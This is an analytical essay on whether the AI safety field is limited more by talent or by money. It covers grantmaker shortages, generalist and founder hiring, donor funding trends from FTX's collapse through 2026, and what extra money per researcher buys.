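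A new grantmaker adds less than the full value of the money they move, because the foundation could still give it away later. In a hiring notice from spring 2026, Coefficient Giving said each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. If a grant loses a fifth of its value when delayed by a year (a guess), recommending $10 million in grants one year earlier is worth $2 million, which is still several times a normal salary. The benefit is larger for projects that would be useless a year later, such as preparing for a vote on a new law.

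### Why the grantmaking posts stay empty

When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel the job, it had no other candidate left to offer it to. In late 2025 the technical team wanted three or four more grantmakers and doubted it would find enough who met its standard. It wants people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them prefer to do research. Those who know the field well usually have jobs they want to keep. Mendel adds that some strong researchers who apply lack other qualities the work requires.

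These are shortages in which funded posts stay unfilled, and they are not limited to technical specialists. The spring 2026 notice advertised more than ten posts for grantmakers and senior generalists across five teams, one of them working on biosecurity. Most did not require deep technical expertise, yet the foundation described people as its biggest bottleneck.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek reports a conversation with a grantmaker in AI governance, who said that foundations usually have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares their aims and an experienced one from outside the community. The grantmaker thought the young, committed candidate was usually the better choice, because commitment and initiative don't depend on experience. Moving a senior person into grantmaking also takes them away from other important work.

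Critics worry that some governance grantmakers have hardly any experience of the advocacy they fund. One grantmaker replied that advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked, so they learn less from years of experience than one might expect. This is a fair point about judging whether a campaign reduced extinction risk, but it is less convincing about practical matters, such as whether a budget is realistic or an applicant knows how a legislature works. An experienced advocate should be able to judge those. Zurek notes that the grantmaker had entered the profession early and so had a personal reason to defend hiring young people.

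Advice to job-seekers is similarly divided. 80,000 Hours says people often move into grantmaking after becoming excellent generalists in a particular field. But Hazell went to Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school, and Mendel thinks even junior grantmakers can help shape the technical team's strategy. If they are right, the field could train grantmakers much faster than it trains research supervisors.

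### Less scrutiny, or more people to share it

One objection is that the foundations are creating their own bottleneck, since they could hire people who fall slightly short of their standard or spend less time on each grant. Mendel's team expected to lower its hiring standard a little, but feared that lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm. Mendel admitted that this might be the wrong trade-off.

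Coefficient Giving has since shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for him to start an institute. Coefficient Giving still considers staff time the main limit on its impact.

Whether lighter scrutiny is worthwhile depends on the effects of funding weak projects. In the invented example, a grantmaker checks 20 proposals carefully and funds all five good ones. Suppose quicker checks let the same person cover 60 proposals, 15 of them good, but the grantmaker then misses three good projects and funds nine weak ones. The foundation now supports 12 good projects instead of five. If weak projects only waste money, a foundation with money to spare should accept the quicker checks.

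But if each weak project does as much harm as a good one does good, quick checks reduce the net benefit from five to three (12 − 9). With these numbers, quick checks stop being worthwhile once the harm from a weak project reaches about 78% of the benefit from a good one. A foundation that mostly funds small experiments can therefore check projects less carefully than one that funds political campaigns or companies, whose failures can damage other people's work.

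A foundation could also give more to organisations it already knows, such as METR, because they need little investigation. But the next million dollars may do less good at an established group than at a new one, and a grantee may not want to depend on a single donor. Coefficient Giving puts much of its effort into starting organisations to fill particular gaps, which takes far more staff time than renewing a grant. Its shortage of grantmakers is therefore partly a result of its strategy.

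Another solution is to let more people make funding decisions. In the discussion of *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking*, a critic of Coefficient Giving complained that most of its grantmakers did not understand the hardest technical problems well enough. The critic had sent the foundation about ten names. Many of these people did not want to give up research but were interested in "regranting", in which a donor gives outsiders a budget to distribute as they see fit.

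Some funders already work in a similar way. Manifund lets regrantors make independent decisions and can pay out a grant within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses temporary evaluators. The table compares them with Coefficient Giving, using rough figures from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Money given in 2025 | Average grant | AI safety staff in 2026 | Money per staff member |
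|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 226 | $400 million | $1.8 million | 70 | $5.7 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 | $35 million | $390,000 | 8 | $4.4 million |
| Manifund | 234 | $6 million | $26,000 | 1 | $6 million |

Manifund, with one member of staff, made as many grants as Coefficient Giving, but they were far smaller. The three funders granted similar amounts per employee. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 was probably higher than $5.7 million, because it has hired people since. The table also leaves out the time that regrantors and temporary evaluators spend. Sharing decisions with people outside a foundation brings in knowledge that its staff may lack, and it suits small grants well. But these figures are not evidence that it would also move large sums with less work, which will matter if Anthropic's shareholders donate as much as many people expect.

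### Operations staff and field-builders

Operations staff handle contracts, pay, recruitment and events, while field-builders run fellowships, advise newcomers or match candidates with employers. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026) argues that a shortage of such people is now the main limit on the field. It counts about seven fellowships for people outside research, which take about 300 fellows a year, and more than 20 for researchers, which take 2,000 to 2,500.

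Of the seven programmes, Horizon and Talos prepare people for policy work in the United States and the European Union, Tarbell trains journalists, Frame trains other communicators, and Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab support founders. Only Pathfinder, which is for people who run university AI safety groups, is mainly about field-building, but most of its fellows intend to become researchers. None of the seven is a general course in running an organisation. The post estimates that Pathfinder and a few places on the Astra fellowship lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

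However, according to the same post, the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people doing non-research work. The ratio of one generalist fellow to every seven or eight research fellows is roughly in line with those numbers. The small number of programmes is therefore weak evidence of a shortage unless generalist jobs are growing faster than research jobs or are harder to fill.

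The post says that these roles are harder to fill. It reports that in recent hiring rounds, research openings often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings might attract hundreds, of whom only zero to five met the basic requirements. The post doesn't name the organisations or say how many rounds it considered. It also announced the Generator Residency, a new three-month programme for generalists run by the field-building organisation Kairos and by Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. The programme's organisers had a clear interest in the conclusion, though they may also have started the programme because they believed it.

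Other employers describe the problem differently. Kidd said that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations jobs because so many people apply. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a leader at a small research organisation said that hiring for operations was not among its main challenges. The organisation had filled its last difficult post through a personal recommendation.

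People disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Finance, law and human resources require professional skill but little knowledge of AI safety, so employers can recruit from the general labour market. Someone who chooses fellows or advises donors needs to know which research is promising and which organisations do it well. Senior posts are especially hard to fill because, according to Zurek, most candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people with no particular commitment to the cause. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers even if it can pay them.

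Employers disagree about how much commitment to require. Kidd thinks many operations jobs don't need much. A commenter who used to run AI Safety Australia and New Zealand agreed that an accountant might be happy to remain an accountant. For other jobs, the commenter argued that an employer who hires someone with little understanding of the field's strategy must either limit that person's promotion or risk putting them in charge of decisions they can't make well. Another organisation might also hire them later for a job that doesn't suit them. An employer could reduce these problems by being clear about which jobs lead to strategic decisions.

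**Organisers in other movements.** Zurek wrote that employers can find experienced field-builders in almost no groups outside AI safety. A reader called this astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour, religious and voter-registration movements. The reader noted that the Sierra Club alone has about 4 million members and chapters in every American state. Tens of thousands of people do organising work in such movements, and many are easy to find online. The reader suggested that AI safety organisations that can't find them may not be looking in the right places.

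Zurek had told an earlier commenter that such people exist, but that they have no shared professional community and rarely have "fieldbuilding" in their job titles. That makes them harder to find, but it doesn't show that they are scarce. A union organiser would have to learn which AI safety work is useful, and that may take months. Much of the rest of the job, such as recruiting volunteers and running events, would be familiar.

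The organiser of a careers bootcamp made a similar point in a comment on *AI safety is maturing*. The organiser was surprised to read that employers lacked experienced professionals, said the bootcamp had many who wanted to enter AI safety, and asked for an introduction to the employers. Another reader blamed the field's strong preference for insiders. Employers who rely on people they already know can report a shortage while qualified strangers fail to get an interview.

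Some programmes have started to look for experienced people from outside AI safety. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first Generator Residency, where two residents ran a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into the field. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, MATS has opened a 12-week track for founders and field-builders, and one of its mentors accepts people who have helped a startup grow or done well at a leading consultancy for five years.

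Kairos's hiring suggests that a well-funded employer can find generalists quickly. Kairos (2026) reports that it grew from three people in January 2026 to 12 by the autumn, and that it plans to reach 18 by the end of the year. It offers generalists $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Other employers may find hiring harder, because Kairos trains generalists and knows many of them personally. But its growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that there are almost no suitable candidates.

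### Founders and directors

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field should place more value on starting an organisation as a career. Kidd would like the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. At the 25% a year that Kidd estimates for recent growth, it would become only about six times larger. Kidd sees founders and training programmes as the main constraints because a founder can create jobs or training places for many people, whereas another researcher adds only one person to the field.

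Kidd offers two explanations for a lack of founders. The first is that people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be cautious and sceptical, while starting an organisation requires a taste for risk. The second is that the field gives researchers more status than founders, and often more money. Its advice and publicity also focus on researchers, and incubators, which help founders develop and launch a project, arrived late. Kidd says *AI safety undervalues founders* ideally needed more evidence for these claims, and acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder.

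A critic in the discussion replied that anyone who only wants the field to grow could work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can already take on many people. This weakens the claim that growth requires new organisations, but the argument doesn't apply to work that companies are badly placed to do, such as auditing themselves or campaigning for stricter laws.

The critic was more worried about what new founders would build. A nonprofit has no customers whose spending shows whether its work is useful, so its founder needs a good understanding of AI risk. The critic expected young founders without that understanding to end up selling AI companies material for training more capable models. Kidd knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic answered that these businesses had only recently become profitable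 and predicted many more. Kidd's count is reassuring only about the past, and it depends on which organisations one thinks have made AI safer.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no systematic data to confirm or refute a shortage of founders or directors. Zurek guesses that people start tens of AI safety organisations a year and that perhaps only a few are effective. Zurek knew of no incubator that had published evidence that it lacked promising applicants. Zurek suspects that the field could use more founders, but thinks there may already be enough, with too few of them getting support. Incubators and funders look for credibility, which people usually gain through research, so they may overlook people who would be better at running an organisation.

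Vacancies for directors are even harder to count. Zurek had heard of a few organisations that had searched for a leader for a long time. When a director leaves, a researcher may take over out of a sense of duty. The post then looks filled, but the organisation has one fewer researcher and the new director may be a poor manager.

The available figures suggest that enlarging organisations is a bigger problem than starting them. Founders have kept starting technical groups, and MATS says its alumni have started more than 30 initiatives, so research training already produces a good number of founders. But more than half of the groups on McAleese's technical list have five people or fewer. They may stay small because they lack money or because their founders prefer it. MATS blames a lack of managers, and says there are more promising ideas than people able to lead them.

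Coefficient Giving is now paying to find more founders through *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, supported by talent scouts and a reward for successful referrals. The foundation is presumably spending this money because it gets fewer good proposals than it wants. It may lack only founders who can run something large, since it asks for "exceptional people".

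Kairos instead attributes the lack of new projects to incubators, which it thinks give too little support to non-technical projects whose founders are committed to the mission and already know the field well. It plans to open its own incubator in early 2027 to help close that gap. The number of capable people who apply will help show whether founders lack support, as Zurek suspects, or are scarce, as Kidd thinks.

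## The view that money and jobs are scarcer than people

Kairos quadrupled its staff in 2026 because it had money for new jobs and could find people to fill them. Many job-seekers think the rest of the field could do the same, since it has enough capable people and lacks only jobs for them. If they are right, another million dollars would do more good if spent on salaries than on training.

### How many rejected applicants could do the work

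To test this view, we would need to know how many rejected applicants could have done the job. Employers almost never publish that number.

In interviews from 2026, one organisation reported 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and a hiring manager said each round usually produced at least 20 candidates who seemed ready to advance immediately. Some of these candidates would have failed later. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, and a recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their résumés. If a quarter of the 20 could do the job, which is a guess, an employer hiring one person would turn away four capable candidates.

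Those interviews were with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and only seven leaders and recruiters already in it. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an article about the problem, so the sample probably under-represents people who found jobs quickly.

Grant applications offer a better test, because reviewers sometimes record which ones they would fund. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed under Manifund, had $1 million to give away. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money paid for only 33. At the average grant of $30,303, funding the other 58 would have cost

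58 × $30,303 ≈ $1.76 million.

Although 84% of the applications won no endorsement, the money ran out while many endorsed projects were still unfunded. Some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere, since another funder, Lightcone Commons, imports applications from grantmaking.ai. MATS had a similar surplus for summer 2026, with 63 ranked applicants on its waitlist.

Employers may also reject capable outsiders because they don't recognise their ability. They reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each résumé. At that rate, 670 applications take 6 to 56 hours, so a busy employer has good reason to look for familiar signs. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that tested whether candidates knew the AI safety community, such as which events they had attended. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside that community. Several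 people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rule-bound for AI safety.

Applicants outside the United States and Britain face further obstacles. Some work tests require several days in person, which can mean getting a visa. All 15 jobs the OpenAI Foundation was advertising in November were in San Francisco, and a $5 million safety fund from the company Mercor accepts only applicants based in the US or UK. A few funders do look elsewhere. Astralis supports work in Asia and Europe, and a new German fund with €50 million to spend over three to seven years has no geographic focus.

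More money for posts would not solve all of this. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and some employers say they would rather leave a post empty than make the wrong hire. These accounts support the claim that the field overlooks capable people, but they are weaker evidence that it can't afford them, since an employer that leaves a funded post empty for months has the money to hire.

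### What the AI companies choose

Frontier AI companies can afford more safety researchers. Raising the share of safety staff at the four companies Glass.ai studied from 3.4% to 5% would create about 177 posts, equal to more than a quarter of McAleese's count of all technical staff in the field. If each new employee earned $445,000, the top of OpenAI's advertised range, their salaries would total $79 million a year, less than 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

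Some large organisations told MATS that they have internal headcount limits, which is the best evidence that companies hold down staff numbers. These organisations have money, supervisors and willing applicants, so the number of posts limits their hiring. MATS did not say which organisations these were or how many reported such limits.

Companies have also broken up safety teams. In 2023 OpenAI created a team to find ways to control AI systems more capable than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left, and said it was integrating the work into its other research. That may be true, and a company can dissolve a team without employing fewer safety researchers, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to tell how many people still do the work.

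More people left in early 2026. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* reports that Zoe Hitzig, who worked on ethics and policy at OpenAI, resigned over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, also left, writing about how hard it is to let values govern actions. The companies say they invest heavily in safety research. Resignations are poor evidence of a lack of jobs, since each one leaves a post the company can fill. These resignations may show that some experienced people no longer want the jobs, which would make supervisors scarcer.

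Not all the companies limit their teams' growth. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, but apparently by hiring people who need little guidance. Fellows can therefore face a shortage of jobs even while such teams grow quickly.

### The money that vanished in 2022

Nonprofits depend on donors, whose funding can end suddenly. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, by December to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund also gave more than 100 outsiders budgets for recommending grants. FTX collapsed in November amid evidence of fraud, and the fund closed.

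Accounts of how much it gave differ:

- ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) gives the commitments as of 1 September, including over $50 million promised by the outsiders.
- A comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* puts the amount awarded at $150 million to $200 million.
- The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Future Fund* says the fund made grants worth around $100 million.

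They differ partly because a commitment is not yet a payment. Some recipients also gave money back, voluntarily or in legal settlements.

By June the fund had made about $132 million in grants and investments, of which $20 million went directly to 76 AI projects. Another $34 million went to effective altruism, including some programmes that brought people into AI safety. The larger loss was the money people had expected, which *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) puts at several hundred million dollars a year.

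Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, immediately paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism. To set a new standard, it ranked nearly all its grants in those areas from the previous 18 months and sorted them into tiers. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) reports that about 40% of the money had gone to grants in the top four tiers, which would still qualify. Another 30% had gone to the fifth tier, which would qualify only under certain conditions. Open Philanthropy's best guess was that 55% of the money would meet the new standard.

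Even so, Open Philanthropy expected its total giving in these areas to stay level or rise. It raised the standard because it now had to consider projects that FTX would have funded, because a fall in Meta's share price had reduced its resources, and because the number of good projects was growing anyway. An applicant who would have received a grant in early 2022 might therefore get nothing in 2023, even though the foundation was spending just as much.

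By the middle of 2023 grantmakers were describing a shortage of money. For years they had told the researcher John Wentworth that they had money left over after funding every promising project. Wentworth's *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023) says this reversed within a month or two. The post relied mostly on casual conversations, but a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, confirmed in the comments that the fund had raised its standard for funding twice since November 2022, the second time because it was running short of money.

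That August, two people at the fund, Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, published its accounts. It wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months and expected $2.1 million, including matching money from Open Philanthropy:

$6.2 million − $2.1 million = $4.1 million short.

One evaluator, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects in a batch of applications, far more than the fund could afford. Many applicants had just finished MATS and wanted to continue the research they began there, but the field lacked the money to employ them after paying for their training.

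This episode is the strongest evidence that money can be scarcer than people, but the Long-Term Future Fund's funding gap was small enough for ordinary donors to close much of it. Two weeks after the appeal, the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. Linch and calebp then said it was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still use more.

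The number of people FTX's money drew in is less certain. One observer guessed that hundreds made career decisions they could not easily reverse, but nobody appears to have counted them. The fund existed for only nine months, and other factors, such as MATS and better language models, also contributed to growth in that period. The higher standard for grants is well documented, but the claim that FTX created the large pool of applicants is mostly a plausible guess.

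### How much donors give now

Donors give far more today. According to a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, philanthropists will give AI safety nonprofits an estimated $1.6 billion this year, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving, and giving has recently grown about 1.6-fold a year. The post's author is almost certainly Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for donors concerned with the long-term future and elsewhere gives the same advice as the post about selling Anthropic shares early.

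The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* supports a total of about this size:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
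| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 total is almost exactly $1.6 billion. But the table counts some money twice, since funders give to one another, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Many of the 2026 figures are also for planned spending. By 1 November, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed about $287 million in grants for the year. Three large grants missing from those lists add at least $240 million, so outsiders could see only about half of the planned $1 billion.

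Even with these doubts, money seems to have grown faster than the workforce. If the field had 1,700 full-time equivalents at the end of 2026, near the top of the range that McAleese's count suggests, $1.6 billion would be about $940,000 per worker. The 1,700 includes company and government staff whom philanthropists don't pay. Grants also cover computing and may last several years, so this isn't a salary. But if giving grows by 60% a year and the workforce by 17% to 40%, the amount per worker rises by 14% to 37% a year, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of money.

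The LessWrong post nevertheless argues that funders spend too little. It compares what nonprofits will need with what donors could eventually give. Suppose spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually, while invested money doubles every year. The amount that donors would have to set aside today to pay for all of it is

$1.5 billion ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6) ≈ $6.7 billion,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The post expects more than $100 billion, in today's value, to become available for AI safety. The result depends heavily on the two growth rates, which the post admits. If investments grew only 1.7-fold a year, the cost would be almost $25 billion, though that is still well below $100 billion.

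The post also includes a guess that another $1 billion for nonprofits would do as much good as lowering the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. It doesn't explain how this number was reached, so the guess is mainly evidence that the author thinks good projects still lack funding.

Yet Stein-Perlman estimated in a forum comment that one year of work by all AI safety nonprofits is worth about as much as $50 billion of extra donations. A researcher who contributes one five-thousandth of that work would then be worth $10 million a year, many times a researcher's salary. Stein-Perlman added that people newly attracted to the field tend to contribute much less than average. Someone can therefore believe both that funders should spend more and that excellent researchers are scarcer than money.

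Much of the expected $100 billion is also not yet cash. A large part is shares in Anthropic, which employees may not be able to sell until mid-2027. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets for causes of all kinds, then reduces it to account for how much donors can sell, how much they will choose to give, and how much of that will go to AI safety.

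Donors also disagree about when to spend. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that they should invest now and give most of their money once AI systems are rapidly improving AI. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft of his argument suggests that a large donor might give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund would prefer 30% to 50%. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion now could provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' shares in AI companies will have grown too, and the gift might be 1% of a trillion dollars in annual funding. Manifund also argues that new organisations need time to build trust and learn what works, and that a larger gift later can't make up for lost time.

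Manifund distributes grants, so it benefits when donors give sooner, but its point about time is good. If most donors take MacAskill's advice, nonprofits could run short of money for salaries while their donors grow richer. The OpenAI Foundation has met similar criticism. *AI 161 Part 2* objects that the $1 billion the foundation has promised to spend in 2026 is less than 1% of its assets, and that most of the money will go to causes unrelated to catastrophic risk.

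### Why campaigns lack money when research has plenty

American tax law makes it easier to fund research than political work. Charities, or 501(c)(3) organisations, may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. Groups that mainly lobby usually register as 501(c)(4) organisations instead. Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to political 501(c)(4) groups, as a reader pointed out in a comment to Transformer, a publication about AI.

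If a donor who pays tax at 40% gives away $1 million of income, a charity can receive all of it, but a lobbying group can receive only $600,000 because the donor must pay the tax first.

Private foundations face stricter limits. Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, cannot pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. It can fund research on a proposed law, but it can't simply pay a group to lobby Congress to pass it. The field's largest donor can therefore do little for some of the field's most political work, however much money it has. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety projects Good Ventures funds, because they include work that Good Ventures can't easily support.

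The law explains only part of the gap. By early 2025 Good Ventures had also stopped funding many right-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and organisations linked to the LessWrong community. It could legally have supported much of this work. Two charities it no longer funded then had to appeal to other donors:

- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, said it needed about $2 million to get through the next year.
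- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by then mainly an advocacy organisation, sought $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports about $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching money, or 57% of the target.

MIRI received major new donations in early 2026, so its funding shortage was shorter than it had feared. Longview Philanthropy called American policy advocacy an underfunded priority and funded it in 2025.

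Funding delays can hurt political campaigns more than they hurt research. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that a dollar given after an election or a vote can't buy what it could have bought before. A campaign group that must wait months for a grant may receive it after the only vote that matters to its work. Manifund expected total spending on the 2026 American elections to reach $20 billion, more than ten times the year's philanthropy for AI safety.

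Anthropic's shareholders could help, because individuals can give to lobbying groups in ways that foundations cannot. Critics doubt that many will, because they expect people who made their fortunes at an AI company to prefer technical research to campaigns that would slow the company down. They also fear that nonprofits hoping for such gifts will avoid criticising Anthropic. One donor with different views is Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. In 2026 the fund recommended $63 million of grants in its main round, more than twice the upper end of its estimate. But it refuses to fund work that it expects to inflame public debate about AI, which could exclude some campaigners.

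Money is most clearly scarce today for lobbying and election work, and for groups that Good Ventures can't or won't fund, including many outside the United States. It is clearly not scarce for an established evaluator such as METR. People starting out in research fall somewhere in between. The Long-Term Future Fund made only 20 grants in 2025, down from 100 to 200 a year, and closed in 2026. BlueDot has since made more than 1,200 grants, nearly all in 2026, and decides on its smaller ones in five days on average. They average about $7,000, which is enough to fund a short project but not a job. A newcomer can now get money to try AI safety research quite easily, but may still find nobody who will pay them to continue.

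## Whether the field can grow quickly without losing quality

Funders can double their grants and soon get almost twice as much good research if capable people are waiting for jobs, as many job-seekers believe. But if experienced researchers are scarce, much of the extra money will raise their pay or move them between employers. Coefficient Giving has begun to find out which is closer to the truth.

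### The expansion of 2026

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the foundation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI grants might not rise dramatically that year. New organisations take up a lot of grantmakers' time at first, and Berger preferred long-term growth to a quick increase. But by late summer the foundation expected its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building to almost triple. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

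Its leaders wanted to hurry because they had come to think that AI could transform the world within a few years. They also expected other donors to arrive with much more money, and wanted organisations to have time to hire and plan before then.

Much of the expansion consists of very large grants. Most of the foundation's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. The foundation encourages grantees it trusts to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, but expects to keep refusing many good proposals so it can concentrate on the most important ones.

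Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was founded in June and announced the grant in early July. Resolution wants stronger reasons than test results for trusting an AI system more capable than any human. It combines mathematical theory with experiments, pursues several approaches at once in case most of them fail, and plans to use AI heavily in the research.

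According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Coefficient Giving has committed $108 million outright. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs, which limits Coefficient Giving's loss if Resolution can't find enough good people. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If the full grant paid for 60 people for three years (a guess), it would come to about $890,000 per person per year, so much of it is presumably for computing.

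### Where the Anthropic money stands

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Two months earlier, Stan (2026) had written in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. OpenAI has not yet done so.

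Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. The holdings that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists for the end of September add up to 1.70 billion shares, including some stock options. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports a record closing price of $126 on 4 December. At that price the pledge is worth

0.80 × 1.70 billion × $126 ≈ $171 billion.

Two weeks earlier the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. On 4 December the shares traded between $111.52 and $128.27. The pledge is worth about $23 billion more at the higher price than at the lower one, a difference about 14 times what philanthropists are expected to give AI safety nonprofits this year.

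The prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the donations will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes.

Anthropic separately plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $83 billion on 4 December, into a public benefit fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, and that one of its main areas of focus is how AI affects workers. Including the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, the company expects about a fifth of its shares to serve public purposes.

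If the founders gave even 1% of their pledge to AI safety each year, the field would receive $1.7 billion a year, slightly more than its estimated philanthropic income for 2026.

### What more money per person buys

Giving to AI safety has recently grown about 60% a year, and the number of technical researchers perhaps 25%. If both continue, the money available per person rises by

1.60 ÷ 1.25 − 1 = 28% a year

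and doubles in just under three years.

As an invented example, suppose the field has 100 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, or $20 million in total. A year later it has 125 researchers and $32 million. At the old cost per researcher, it would spend $25 million, leaving $7 million for higher pay, computing or savings.

Spending the whole $7 million on salaries would raise the cost of each researcher to $256,000. Higher pay adds research only if it attracts people who would otherwise do other work, keeps people who would have left, or lets researchers work more effectively. Berger noted that some candidates for the foundation's own jobs could earn millions a year doing safety work at a large AI company. The foundation won't match that, but it was considering more competitive pay and expected to help other safety organisations offer it too. Resolution pays well above the usual nonprofit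 rate but doesn't match the shares that companies offer. The field gains a researcher if higher pay persuades an engineer to leave a product team for Resolution, but hiring someone from Google DeepMind's safety team adds only whatever that person can do better in the new job.

Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, studied how much public research money goes into higher pay. He compared federal research spending with the incomes of American scientists and engineers, as reported in a large household survey over more than two decades. Incomes rose significantly when spending rose, especially in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee estimated that calculations that ignore this rise in pay overstate the effects of research funding by 30 to 50%. Private firms also had to pay the higher wages,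 so public funding displaced some private research.

How much of an increase goes to pay depends on how readily new people come forward. If 1% higher pay brings in *ε*% more researchers, a 1% increase in total payroll buys approximately

*ε*/(1 + *ε*)% more researchers,

and the rest goes to higher pay. With *ε* = 0.5, only a third of the extra money buys more researchers. With *ε* = 4, four-fifths of it does.

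Goolsbee's result probably applies better to senior safety researchers than to junior ones. A country can't produce many more physicists within a year or two, but a field of several hundred people can recruit from the much larger pool of machine-learning engineers. People who can lead safety research take years to train, so higher pay mostly affects where they work. When METR or Resolution raises its offers, small nonprofits and government institutes must pay more or lose staff.

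More computing power helps researchers who can't afford to run their experiments. Most MATS fellows spent far less than their $12,000 computing allowance, so doubling it would not help them much. Resolution, however, expects to use a lot of computing power for AI systems that help with the reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments.

If saved, the $7 million would cover a little over three months of costs for the 125 researchers. It would add no research straight away, but an employer with savings can offer permanent jobs and keep its staff if a donor collapses, as FTX did in 2022.

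### New researchers or the same ones in new jobs

All seven founders that Resolution named at its launch already worked in AI safety, so their move created a new organisation but added no researchers to the field. Three came from the UK AI Security Institute and four from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to AI safety.

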